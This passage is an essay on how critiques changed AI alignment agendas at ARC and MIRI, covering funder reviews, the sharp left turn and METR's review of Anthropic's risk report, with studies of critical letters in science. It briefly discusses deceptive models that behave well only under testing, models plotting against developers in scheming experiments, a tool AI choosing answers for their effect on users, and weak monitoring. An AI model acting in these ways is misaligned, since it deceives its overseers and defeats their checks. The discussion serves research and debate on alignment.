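While at ARC, Matolcsi volunteered to write public accounts of the agenda. Christiano and Mark Xu had the fullest picture of the plan, and he kept putting off the writing because he could not describe their views in a way that sounded right to them. In his series, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he warned that he had probably misrepresented some of their views and that his knowledge was going out of date. Outsiders would still have struggled to write anything comparable, because ARC had published so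 little about its plans. ARC recommended the series to its readers in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*.

Matolcsi worried most about what the team called empirical regularities. For example, the early language model GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the words usually appeared together in its training text. Any deeper reason lies in American politics, not in the network, so ARC has to accept some facts without explanation. But then researchers might also accept "the model behaves nicely whenever we ask it to" as just another pattern in the data. ARC needs to explain this pattern, because a deceptive model could also show it during testing. Matolcsi knew of no good way to tell the two cases apart.

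At the time, ARC set no cutoff for which explanations to look for. Instead, an automated search would have a fixed budget of computing power and use it on the most important explanations first. Matolcsi's second objection was that nobody knew how to divide this budget. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. By most standards, an explanation that mentions gravity is better than one that doesn't. The search might therefore use up its budget rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model never learned, before it reached anything related to deception. ARC could limit the search to explaining what the model itself has learned, but Matolcsi doubted that this idea made sense.

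The team had considered using a trusted but slow AI to judge whether each of the model's actions was catastrophic. The search would then focus on whatever affected that judgment. Matolcsi thought this might make the problem easier in theory, but said ARC had no plan for tracing the judgment back into the model.

Matolcsi also had doubts about the no-coincidence principle. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe the Hadamard conjecture, which is about square grids of plus and minus ones, but the team could not find a simple reason for it to be true. This more or less committed ARC to saying that either the conjecture is false or everyone has missed the reason. He found this an awkward claim for an alignment plan to depend on.

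He put the chance of the ambitious plan working at about zero, and reported that his colleagues usually said 10–20%. He didn't go a little higher partly because, with so much at stake, even a small chance would have persuaded him to return to ARC. His estimate therefore reflects his decision to leave at least as much as the plan's prospects.

He also described a result that would change his mind. ARC was then studying small networks trained on tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. Everything about such a network has a mathematical explanation in principle, so empirical regularities do not arise. If ARC found one method that explained several of these networks, trained on different tasks, he would be very surprised and would have some hope for realistic models.

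### How ARC replied

An ARC researcher replied that Matolcsi had described the plan and the common objections to it well, but preferred to defend a more modest goal, a theory of explanations good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. The researcher thought such a theory would probably be useful for something. Matolcsi answered that even this goal required solving the problem of empirical regularities.

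After discussing it with others, the researcher largely agreed. Any model that could be dangerous will have learned from real-world data, so nobody can explain it without dealing with facts about that data. The researcher still thought the problem would become easier once ARC had a theory of explanations, but now said it was worth working on both in parallel to some extent.

On the scale of responses, this was a revised claim. It could have become a revised plan, but about a year later Winer wrote that ARC had spent "very little time thinking concretely" about real-world data. He did think the problem had recently become a series of manageable technical questions, but the team had not yet worked on them.

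In 2026 someone who had recently returned to ARC posted a longer reply to Matolcsi. ARC now intends to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system, and to accept unexplained facts only about data from outside it. Previously, the team had imagined accepting a rule of thumb such as "a queen is worth nine pawns" without further explanation. The commenter agreed that this had been worrying, since ARC might have accepted a model's honesty in the same way. ARC now hopes to calculate how much losing a queen hurts a particular chess program's chances, and to do so more accurately than by playing out many games.

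The commenter also said that the plan no longer needs a way to divide effort among facts. A single explanation, about as large as the model, would develop during training and cover the structure the model had learned. The estimator, the program that uses the explanation to make predictions, would handle details without any structure. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a program that reads 100 bits but uses only the first ten to determine its answer. Those ten bits can take 1,024 values, and the program happens to answer yes for 49% of them. The explanation only has to record that the other 90 bits don't matter. There is no reason for the 49%, so the estimator calculates it by checking the cases.

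This answers only part of the objection. The commenter acknowledged that ARC still has to decide which facts about the outside data to model, and proposed preferring simple ones. A model needs very few parameters to represent the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". The claim that a model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts about the world should exclude it. This seems a reasonable way to separate Matolcsi's two cases, but ARC has not tested it, and the commenter said it was not the team's main focus. More broadly, the commenter claimed that ARC's answers had become less ambiguous and easier to falsify, which would help ARC succeed or fail sooner.

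### What the new plan has achieved

The new plan centres on a conjecture that ARC calls the matching sampling principle. If a tester runs a network on N random inputs and averages the outputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, at most about as long as the network's list of parameters, that lets an estimator do at least as well in about the same time. An explanation could simply contain the answer, so ARC requires it to work for questions chosen at random.

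The estimator must also not extrapolate from checked inputs to unchecked ones without an explanation of why they should be similar. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, of which there are about a million, and a rough first calculation puts its average output at 0. A tester tries a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would put the average at 1. Without an explanation, ARC's estimator would put it at about 0.0001, because it would revise the estimate only for the hundred inputs tested. One reason for this rule is that a model that behaves well only on inputs that look like tests could produce the same hundred results.

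In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) beat sampling for one simple type of network. Their method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the average value of each unit, how pairs of units vary together, and then more complicated dependencies. They proved that, for sufficiently wide networks and small enough errors, it needs less computation than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. In experiments with networks 256 units wide, using the same amount of computation, its error was about 1,000 times lower than sampling's with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times lower with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

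The results for rare events are closer to what ARC needs for safety. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, the method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30%. That many samples would usually not include the event.

But these networks were untrained, with random weights, and the researchers chose a simple distribution for the inputs, so neither of Matolcsi's main objections can arise. Wu and colleagues list trained networks and real-world data among the open problems. ARC has reported some progress on trained networks with two layers, but Winer wrote that the team did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify a network's structure and use it in an estimate. He added that continued failure at this would be "a huge red flag".

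Matolcsi's own test also remains unmet. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano announced that he had come back as executive director. ARC replied in the comments that the team could not yet explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining AlgZoo, its collection of small trained models, would be a huge milestone.

Christiano described the agenda as two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, to which he gives less than even odds. The second bet is essentially the second step of his early post, which he considered the riskiest part then too. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, the bottom of the range that Matolcsi reported. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant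 probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

### Whether the criticism changed the plan

ARC's new focus counts as a revised plan, but it is much less clear that Matolcsi caused it. The dates are consistent with this, since ARC's list of posts puts the announcement of his series just before *Competing with sampling*. But that post describes a change of focus that had already produced most of the year's progress. He may also have been making the same arguments privately for a year or more.

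The new plan addresses one of his objections better than the other. It removes most of the need to divide explanatory effort, which he had called crucial, but it mostly postpones the problem of empirical regularities. ARC was already postponing that problem before he left, when it chose to study small networks on mathematical tasks.

There are also strong rival explanations for the agenda's development. Winer attributes it to a cycle in which the matching sampling principle suggested concrete problems, and progress on those problems clarified the larger plan. Jacob Hilton, now ARC's vice-president of research, had also discussed an earlier overview of the agenda with a different critic. He conceded that ARC had focused too much on narrow requirements for its theory and said it should look for concrete cases that would test its intuitions, which closely resembles what ARC then did.

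ARC's own account does not credit Matolcsi either. *Competing with sampling* justifies the new goal as more concrete and more directly tied to useful applications. Winer mentions the series mainly to say that it predates much of the current plan. The 2026 comment clearly takes up Matolcsi's criticism, answering it point by point, but the plan could already have changed for other reasons.

His influence on the plan may be impossible to separate from other influences. He had learned about many of the obstacles from the team's own discussions, and ARC named him as a contributor to later research, so he could have affected the plan through his work as well as his criticism. His colleagues may have looked for a plan that avoided dividing up explanatory effort because he had convinced them that dividing it was hopeless. They may equally have been working on the mathematics of sampling and noticed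 that they no longer needed to divide it. Only people who were at ARC at the time could say which happened.

### A critic who withdrew his objection

Another critic changed his mind during a work trial of about three months at ARC. He had gone partly to see whether he could make the best case for the agenda, but left believing that it rested on a confusion. ARC wanted a single theory that combined statistical estimates with logical proof. He thought these were separate subjects that happened to overlap in a few examples. He pointed out that chemists and information theorists are both interested in DNA, but that this does not mean there is a combined theory of chemistry and information.

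He later withdrew this objection in a public post, after talking with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He had heard about the no-coincidence principle at ARC but had not seen why it mattered. He now saw that anyone looking for all the possible reasons for a surprising behaviour will need both statistics and logic.

A program's last output bit might always be 0 for a statistical reason or a logical one. Statistically, the bit might depend on only three of the input bits, which have eight possible combinations. A rule chosen at random for those eight cases would give 0 every time with a chance of 1 in 256, which is unlikely but not outrageous. Logically, the program might output 0 whenever some mathematical statement holds, and that statement might be a theorem. A theory that left out either kind of reason would fail to explain some programs.

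He withdrew only some of his criticisms. He still expected logic and cryptography to limit what ARC could explain, and he thought its results so far were not exciting enough to show that the field was productive. He also wondered why Aaronson had persuaded him when ARC's staff had failed to. He suspected that sharing a mathematical language with Aaronson had helped clear up his confusion, but also that he had been swayed by his respect for Aaronson, whom he would not have expected to hold silly views. Longino would accept the first as a good reason to change one's mind, but the second is closer to deferring to someone's reputation.

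By his own account, ARC had taken his criticism very well. Several of its researchers had told him about the principle during his stay, but he still misunderstood a basic part of the agenda for months after he left. A critic working only from ARC's published posts could easily make the same mistake and would have fewer chances to discover it.

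## Critiques by outsiders, funders and paid reviewers

Matolcsi could criticise ARC's agenda in detail because he had spent 15 months working on it. Most external critics have no such experience. If one still influences a team, it may be because the argument is good enough to persuade the team whoever makes it. But the critic may also control money the team needs or have seen its unpublished work. It is often hard to tell which of these mattered, because funders also make arguments and usually get better access than other outsiders.

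### Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute

MIRI was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute, which donors kept asking about. He relied only on information the institute had made public.

The institute wanted to work out how to give a very powerful AI a "Friendly" utility function, a mathematical statement of goals that would be good for people if the AI pursued them. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% even if the institute built such an AI, wrote what it believed was an airtight argument that the goals were safe, and had 100 of the world's most qualified people check it. He thought the definition of safety might be wrong, or the AI might have good goals but a flawed model of the world,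 and nobody would have tested any of it beforehand. He quoted a comment that cryptographers still make mistakes of this kind in security proofs after decades of practice.

Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would calculate the best route in the same way and then drive there. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave out the action, and a very capable tool could then help people design a safe agent. He had found almost nothing by the institute on why advanced AI would have to be an agent.

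His last technical objection was that the institute's scenario was too specific. More limited software might transform the world first, or programmers might find that making a system intelligent already involved making it helpful. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

The rest of the critique was about the organisation. Karnofsky complained that it had few impressive endorsements, avoided tests of its own ability, and believed without good evidence that its staff were unusually rational. It seemed to spend most of its time on activities other than AI or the theory of Friendliness. In 2009 it had also lost $118,803 to theft, about 22% of that year's budget.

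He concluded that donors would probably help the institute's mission more by withholding money than by giving it. Those who cared about the cause could put their donations in a fund reserved for it. He hoped for one of three results: someone would change his mind and he would try to raise money for the institute, the institute would accept his objections and improve, or its supporters would leave and free up resources for others. He was advising the institute's donors on what to do with their money, although he was not offering a grant himself.

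### What the institute said and did

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, had read a draft of the critique. He generally agreed that its complaints were either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or wrong but not yet answered in clear writing. Karnofsky printed this response at the top of the critique and counted it in the institute's favour.

Yudkowsky answered the argument about tools in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He thought a team building a tool would need almost the same specialists as a team building an agent. Both systems need a model of the world and a way to find the user's wishes in it, and neither can check every possible plan. He also argued that a tool is less simple than it sounds. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence to produce a cure for cancer, people may be unable to check whether it is right. If they require plans they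 can understand, the tool has to choose its explanations partly by their effect on the user.

Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader, in which someone asks the tool for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool answers, accurately, that they will soon die of it whatever they do. It has predicted that the person will respond by killing themselves, which removes the disease at no cost.

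He was less patient with the complaint that the institute had ignored tools. Several well-known AI researchers had their own supposedly obvious solutions to the problem, none of which was to build tools. Most software also acts without human approval. Cars adjust their fuel mix without input from the driver, and trading programs buy and sell within microseconds. Muehlhauser added that even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could still build an agent.

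Karnofsky thanked them both but still disagreed about tools. He thought the institute's replies were stronger if its mission was broad, but that a broad mission also called for stronger evidence of competence. A group with a narrow mission could set clear expectations and let outsiders hold it to them.

Within a year, MIRI (2013) had announced its new name and said it had gone from doing three things to one. It had moved its rationality training to a separate organisation and sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University. After dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than 20 outsiders, it had decided to do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) reported more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all previous years combined, although some of these were delayed until 2013.

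This counts as "moved resources" on the scale of responses, and it closely matches Karnofsky's complaint about unrelated activities. But much of it was already under way. A strategic plan from August 2011 had put research first, and Muehlhauser pointed out in the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that improvements had accelerated since he and the new director of development arrived in September 2011.

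The sale of the conference also had another cause. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, in mid-2012 the institute provisionally decided to reduce outreach and began negotiating with Singularity University, which had offered to buy the Summit. The critique, which came only shortly before, may have made the offer look more attractive, but the institute would have had a reason to consider selling even without the critique.

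People inside the institute disagreed about whether withholding money would have helped. One of Muehlhauser's colleagues argued that the reforms could not have happened at previous levels of funding. Muehlhauser replied that many of them cost very little and came from reading standard advice and asking experienced people. When he called the institute's advisers, most said that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. The colleague later explained that the money had mattered because it kept the institute going until it found someone who could run it.

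The technical objections seem to have had less effect. Karnofsky had said that the theory of Friendliness would probably be irrelevant, but the institute used its new freedom to do more work on it. His critique did make the institute easier to criticise, because its focus was now narrower and donors could judge it by its mathematics.

### The critic changes his mind

Karnofsky kept questioning the institute. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records a meeting at which he asked who was doing what, and then what exactly Paul Christiano was working on. Few critics without money to give could expect an organisation's leaders to take such questions.

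In September 2016 Karnofsky wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he now took the risks of advanced AI much more seriously. By then he was running Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had grown out of GiveWell. A longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, explains what persuaded him.

In 2012 he had assumed that some community of experts understood the subject and ignored the institute because they had strong counterarguments. His best guess at those counterarguments was the distinction between tools and agents. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI and found that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risks but had no concrete reasons to dismiss them.

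The biggest change came with the reception of *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought its message was very similar to the institute's, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead it attracted a lot of favourable attention, and the prominent AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that aligning AI with human values was a problem. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms convincing, and he did not see any AI researcher make an argument like his own about tools.

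He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. It seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, and the resulting systems were hard to interpret. He did not abandon the idea of tools, but he now thought it more likely to prove infeasible.

Karnofsky also said that MIRI had fixed some of the organisational faults he had named, particularly its lack of focus. So he partly got two of the results he had hoped for. But his view of the risk changed mostly because of other people's reactions to a book, not because of the replies he received in 2012. He had given the lack of expert support more weight than his own assessment of the arguments, so a better reply from Yudkowsky might not have changed much.

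### A grant with strong reservations

On the day Karnofsky published his change of mind, MIRI (2016) announced a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy for the coming year. It was the largest grant MIRI had received, and the two organisations expected to discuss renewing it the following year.

Open Philanthropy made the grant "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research". It had found the work so hard to evaluate that it set up a review of five papers and results from 2015 and 2016, which MIRI had picked as some of its best. All five belonged to MIRI's agent foundations agenda, the search for a mathematical theory of how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions. One problem in this agenda is how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

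According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2016)* (2016), its technical advisers thought MIRI's research agenda had limited potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research. They also agreed that the agenda was unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy made the grant partly because MIRI had recognised the alignment problem early, might improve its research, and was helping bring more people into the field.

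Someone at MIRI later answered part of this criticism in an online discussion. They said MIRI had chosen two of the papers to illustrate two simple approaches to uncertainty about mathematics that had turned out to be hard to reconcile, not for their technical difficulty. Separating the two ideas had helped lead to logical induction, a result MIRI was much prouder of. They were not surprised that the advisers had missed the point, since MIRI had hardly talked to most of them about the reasons for its agenda. Even a funder that commissions reviews can judge papers without understanding the plan behind them, much as the visiting critic of ARC did.

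In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, published his own assessment of MIRI's agenda. He had once been a research associate at the Singularity Institute, so he was not a hostile outsider, but he was still doubtful. One reason was that the work had gained little support among AI researchers, which made it less useful for attracting new people. He thought MIRI was about the right size.

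A few months later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years, which raised its annual support to 2.5 times the previous amount. Open Philanthropy said that an outstanding machine learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very favourably. It had also made more grants to other AI safety groups by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach over others.

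Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* added $2,652,500 over two years. This grant went through a committee set up to advise on grants to groups connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Open Philanthropy said it saw much the same advantages and disadvantages as before. Its grants to MIRI in 2016, 2017 and 2019 came to about $6.9 million, although it had never been convinced by MIRI's main agenda.

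MIRI changed direction in 2017, when it began the undisclosed programme that Soares later called a failure, but this does not look like a response to the review. The advisers had doubted that agent foundations would help if deep learning succeeded, but the new programme looked for an alternative to how deep learning trains systems. The grants were for general support, so MIRI could spend them on research that the reviewers had not assessed. Open Philanthropy's doubts affected how many people MIRI could hire much more than what they worked on.

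### Was the funder right?

Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind researcher who now works on agent foundations, argued in 2026 that the doubts did great damage. He blamed Karnofsky less for ignoring the institute's warnings for eight years than for giving most of the money to prestigious institutions after accepting those warnings. In Ngo's account, Karnofsky had by then learned that prestige was a poor guide to who understood AI risk. By Ngo's count, MIRI received less than 10% of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding in 2017. University groups received almost $10 million, and OpenAI received $30 million in return for a board seat for Karnofsky.

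Ngo also pointed to a possible conflict of interest, which Open Philanthropy had disclosed. Two of its technical advisers, Christiano and Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. The OpenAI grant may also have had a larger effect than Open Philanthropy expected. Donors had pledged a billion dollars to OpenAI, which would have made the grant about 3% of the total. Ngo cited a report that they gave only $133 million, in which case the grant was over 20%.

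In the most popular comment, a reader objected that Ngo had been too lenient with MIRI. The commenter wrote that MIRI had planned, for about as long as Karnofsky had been wrong about AI, to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team, and that more money in 2016 would have funded the attempt. Ngo asked for evidence that this was still the plan in 2016. The commenter cited a plan that MIRI had stated around 2013, said they could not recall or find any clear retraction until much later, and added a former employee's account of recruitment for a serious push towards advanced AI. Ngo replied that MIRI's plan at least failed gracefully, because its first step was to understand agents and MIRI would get no further without doing so.

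Another commenter had helped develop some of the early mathematics of agent foundations and still enjoyed it, but did not think it had much connection to the AI systems that companies are building now. Open Philanthropy's advisers had said something similar. A third commenter thought that events had largely vindicated the rival approach of Christiano and Amodei, who worked on aligning systems made with existing methods. Ngo accepted their forecast that such methods would lead to advanced AI, but not their research strategy.

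Ngo's criticism seems strongest on expertise. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that no academic field contained the relevant experts, and that nobody he knew of had clearly thought more about the risks than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. It is therefore odd that his organisation counted AI researchers' indifference against MIRI a year later. Dewey did have a separate reason to care about their indifference, since a grant meant to draw new people into the field will work better if it pays for research they find appealing.

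It is harder to say whether MIRI would have made good use of more money. Deep learning has produced today's most capable systems, as the advisers thought it might, and agent foundations has contributed little to making those systems safe. But the agenda was small, so its limited results could mean either that it needed more people or that it deserved fewer.

### Arguments without money

Most external critics don't control any funding. Some of the most careful critiques from such outsiders concern natural abstractions, an agenda John Wentworth has pursued for years. He suspects that different minds learning about the same world will tend to arrive at many of the same concepts. For example, a gas contains a huge number of molecules, but someone at a distance needs only a few facts about it, such as its temperature and pressure, so any efficient learner should come to track those. If this is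 true of concepts in general, people might be able to find their own concepts inside an AI and direct it towards the ones they want.

In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long critique of Wentworth's agenda. They first had to work out what it was, because Wentworth had spread it over many posts, some quite informal. They separated its main claims, wrote out the mathematics more carefully, and then argued that the theorems did not establish those claims. They also said that the agenda included few experiments and lacked both a satisfactory definition of an abstraction and a good enough explanation of how success would help with alignment.

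Wentworth kept the agenda. In later work on natural latents with David Lorell, he gave conditions under which two learners' concepts must correspond, and proved versions of the results that still hold when those conditions are only approximately met. This addressed some of the critics' requests, but he had been looking for better definitions all along and might well have done the same work without the critique. It may have been more useful to other readers, who could now see which parts of the agenda Wentworth had proved and which he only hoped were true.

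In 2025, Summerfield and colleagues criticised experiments on AI scheming, which test whether models covertly pursue goals that their developers did not intend. They compared this work with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, in which researchers read too much into the animals' behaviour, relied heavily on anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory of what would count as language. They saw signs of the same mistakes in research on scheming. For example, a striking transcript in which a model appears to plot against its developers gives little evidence of how often it would do so, or whether it was following a cue in its instructions.

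The paper recommended stronger theory and better controls, and did not claim that models could never scheme. It is difficult to identify an agenda that changed direction because of it. A team could accept all of its advice and go on studying scheming with better experiments, which would be a good outcome but only a modest change of plan. Careful experimenters would have had reasons to add controls even without the paper.

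Neither group of critics could make anyone respond, but their criticisms were specific enough that a researcher could answer them by supplying a definition or running a control.

### Critiques of many agendas at once

In 2022 Soares went through a long list of alignment proposals and asked how each would keep an AI pointed at its intended goal through what he called the sharp left turn. He expected that at some point an AI's abilities would suddenly begin to generalise to almost everything, and that whatever had kept it aligned until then would not generalise with them. Similarly, evolution selected human ancestors for having offspring, but people invented birth control once they became intelligent enough.

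Soares thought that most alignment research agendas did not try to solve the problem of keeping an AI directed at its intended goal after its abilities increase sharply. For example, someone might propose training an AI to be truthful, so that people could ask whether it was plotting against them. Soares answered that nobody yet knows how to make an AI keep pursuing even a simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible, after such an increase. He argued that truth is harder to define than diamond, so the proposal assumes a solution to a harder version of the problem.

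Soares made a related objection to the reporter, which would reveal what the AI knows in ARC's vault problem. In his analogy, scientists scan the brains of mammals throughout evolution and become quite good at interpreting them. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and their tools stop working just when they matter most. If the reporter became more capable along with the AI, people would need a way to keep the reporter honest too. Soares also thought an AI might gain many of its abilities outside training, as people gain theirs from textbooks, in which case training could not correct each step.

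He was kinder to Wentworth. He thought the work on natural abstractions at least addressed the hard problem, since objective concepts might remain recognisable after the change, but he doubted it would work. He also complained that Wentworth was spending most of his time on something else.

Asking the same question about every agenda makes it easy to see what the agendas have in common, which a reader of separate critiques could miss. It also makes the critique depend almost entirely on that question. Soares included an imaginary reply from researchers who doubted the sharp left turn, and answered that they had not offered a solution. But if they were right, they would not need one. The sharp left turn is a background assumption in Longino's sense, and a reader who rejects it has little reason to accept Soares's verdicts on the individual plans.

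Soares wrote both sides of each conversation and warned that he was probably misrepresenting some people. His version of ARC's plan came from another researcher because Christiano had been on holiday. He apologised for not talking to the plans' authors in more depth and invited objections. These caveats are honest, but they also make it easy for the authors to say he had criticised somebody else's plan.

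Wentworth went further in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), a "postmortem" of the field. He compared most alignment researchers to a drunk man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He said that refuting each agenda would take hundreds of pages that nobody would ever write. Instead he linked to Soares's post and some of his own, took the conclusion for granted, and tried to explain how the field had gone wrong.

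Wentworth's main explanation was selection. In his example, a newcomer called Alice works on the vault problem for a few months, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for another subject. Another newcomer, Bob, works on debate and gets some small results. Funders keep supporting Bob because they can see his progress, though they can't tell whether it brings anyone closer to safe AI. Over time, most of the field ends up working on whatever is easy. Wentworth also thought that people flinch away from hard problems and make up reasons afterwards. He proposed recruiting people with roughly the skills of a physicist a few years past their doctorate, and giving them a community of their own.

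The selection argument is plausible, and it does not require anyone to be foolish or dishonest. But Bob is a poor example. Barnes and Christiano reported a serious flaw in debate, and other researchers spent years designing protocols to deal with it. People looking for easy results would probably have chosen another problem.

Wentworth told the researchers he was criticising that they were not his intended audience, and that he would send them elsewhere if they tried to defend their work. This rules out the kind of exchange that Longino calls uptake. In LessWrong's later review of posts from 2024, one reader marked his post down, saying it was wrong about some checkable facts, such as the technical background of people on a well-known training programme. Another found parts of it insightful and marked it up. Wentworth had held up one conference as a good example, but one of its organisers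 called his blanket dismissal unfair and worried that it would make theoretical research harder to promote.

The claim that most of the field is misguided gave no agenda a particular reason to change, because a researcher can easily agree with it and assume it describes somebody else.

### A reviewer with access

In October 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The review examined a safety claim rather than a research agenda. METR asked whether the evidence supported Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low.

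METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

Part of this judgment depended on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A critic with only the published report would therefore have been too generous on this point, however good their reasoning. But readers cannot examine the withheld examples and have to trust METR's description of them. Companies can also choose their reviewers, and a reviewer who hopes to be invited back has some reason to be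 lenient, although METR's conclusions were not especially lenient.

It is too early to know what Anthropic will do about the review. Better monitoring would matter for whether the company can support its next safety claim, but it need not affect any of its research agendas. METR could say that the evidence for low risk was weak without having a view on whether, for example, interpretability or debate was the better long-term plan.

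Critics of agendas would benefit from more access than they usually get. Karnofsky relied on public information in 2012 and was right about much of the organisation, whose faults were visible from outside. His technical guess, that experts had an unstated argument about tools, was wrong, as he learned by meeting them. Open Philanthropy's advisers read MIRI's papers but apparently not its reasons for writing them. Money can buy this access, since a group will explain itself at length to a possible donor. But money also gives the group a reason to tell the donor what they want to hear, and makes it harder to know afterwards whether the group changed because it was persuaded.

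### Organised criticism

Some people have tried to organize criticism instead of relying on whoever happens to be motivated to write it. In 2021 Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret ran a trial of peer review on the Alignment Forum. They asked readers to suggest posts and published detailed reviews of work by Daniel Kokotajlo and Abram Demski. The trial did not become a regular service. Reviewing a post properly took three people a lot of time, and they had no journal to publish in or editor to make authors respond. Five years later, the founders of the planned alignment journal were still complaining about the lack of expert review.

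AI-Plans, a website that collects alignment plans, has held events where participants critique the plans for prizes. This gives newcomers practice and may produce critiques of plans that established researchers would ignore. But participants write for judges, and the people who wrote the plans need not take part, so a critique can win without them ever reading it.

Open Philanthropy was in a better position to act on what it received. Its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest offered $225,000 for essays that might change its views on two questions that informed its grantmaking: how likely advanced AI was to arrive by 2043, and how likely it was to cause an existential catastrophe if it arrived by 2070. There were two prizes each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000.

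One of the top prizes went to Quintin Pope for an essay against the sharp left turn, the assumption behind Soares's verdicts on the whole field. Evolution shapes genes, and for most of history almost everything an animal learned died with it. Pope argued that human abilities grew rapidly when people began to pass on what they learned through culture, which removed an unusual bottleneck. He argued that AI training has no equivalent bottleneck, because a model keeps what it learns from one step to the next, so the human case gives little reason to expect a similar jump.

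When Open Philanthropy announced the winning entries, it said that the judges did not endorse every argument in them and had sometimes rewarded a clear case for a conclusion they rejected. It did not announce any change to its own estimates or grants.

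## What studies of science show about published criticism

Individual cases cannot show how often criticism works, partly because people are more likely to remember a critique that started an argument than one nobody answered. Studies of science use larger samples. They have mostly measured citations, and have found that published criticism hardly affects how often the criticized paper is cited.

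### Letters to leading journals

*The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2024) linked more than 3,000 "critical letters" to the papers they disputed. A critical letter is a short article that disputes an earlier paper, usually in the same journal. Editors or referees normally check it before publication, and the original authors often reply. The letters came from *Nature*, *Science*, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*) and the *Physical Review* journals. These journals are prominent, and most of the letters contain substantial work, such as new data or a partial replication, so if written criticism affects a paper's standing at all, these letters should.

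The critics tended to choose well-known papers. For early citations, the average target in *PNAS* ranked above about 68% of comparable papers in the journal, while in *Physical Review Letters* the figure was only 54%. Famous papers collect citations differently from obscure ones, so Chen and colleagues paired each criticised paper with one that had received no letter. The paired papers came from the same journal and field, appeared at about the same time, and had about as many citations when the letter came out.

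Chen and colleagues then compared how fast each pair's citations grew. A paper with 10 citations when the letter appeared and 40 three years later has a growth ratio of 4. If the letters reduced citations, the criticised papers would have lower ratios than their partners. They found no statistically significant difference in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* or *Physical Review Letters*. In the other *Physical Review* journals, the criticised papers had slightly higher ratios, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

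A similar comparison looked at the criticised papers' first and last authors, who usually carried out or led the work. In the five years after a letter, their output and citations changed about as much as those of similar researchers who had not received one. This result is less secure because many of these authors had no close match.

The study also excludes papers that journals later retracted. This was reasonable, since retraction has effects of its own, but it removes some of the cases in which critics were most successful.

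Most people who cited the criticised papers may never have seen the letters. For criticised papers in the general journals, only about 10% of citations in the first few years came from papers that also cited the letter. For the physics journals, the share was about 15%. Both shares later fell. Papers citing both tended to be modestly closer in subject to the original. For *Nature*, the average paper citing both was closer in subject than 59% of all papers citing the original, where 50% would mean no tendency.

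Chen and colleagues think the best explanation for the letters' lack of effect is that few researchers saw them. They could not test this directly, because they had no record of who had read what. Some researchers may have read a letter, found it unconvincing and seen no reason to mention it.

### Fisheries and economics

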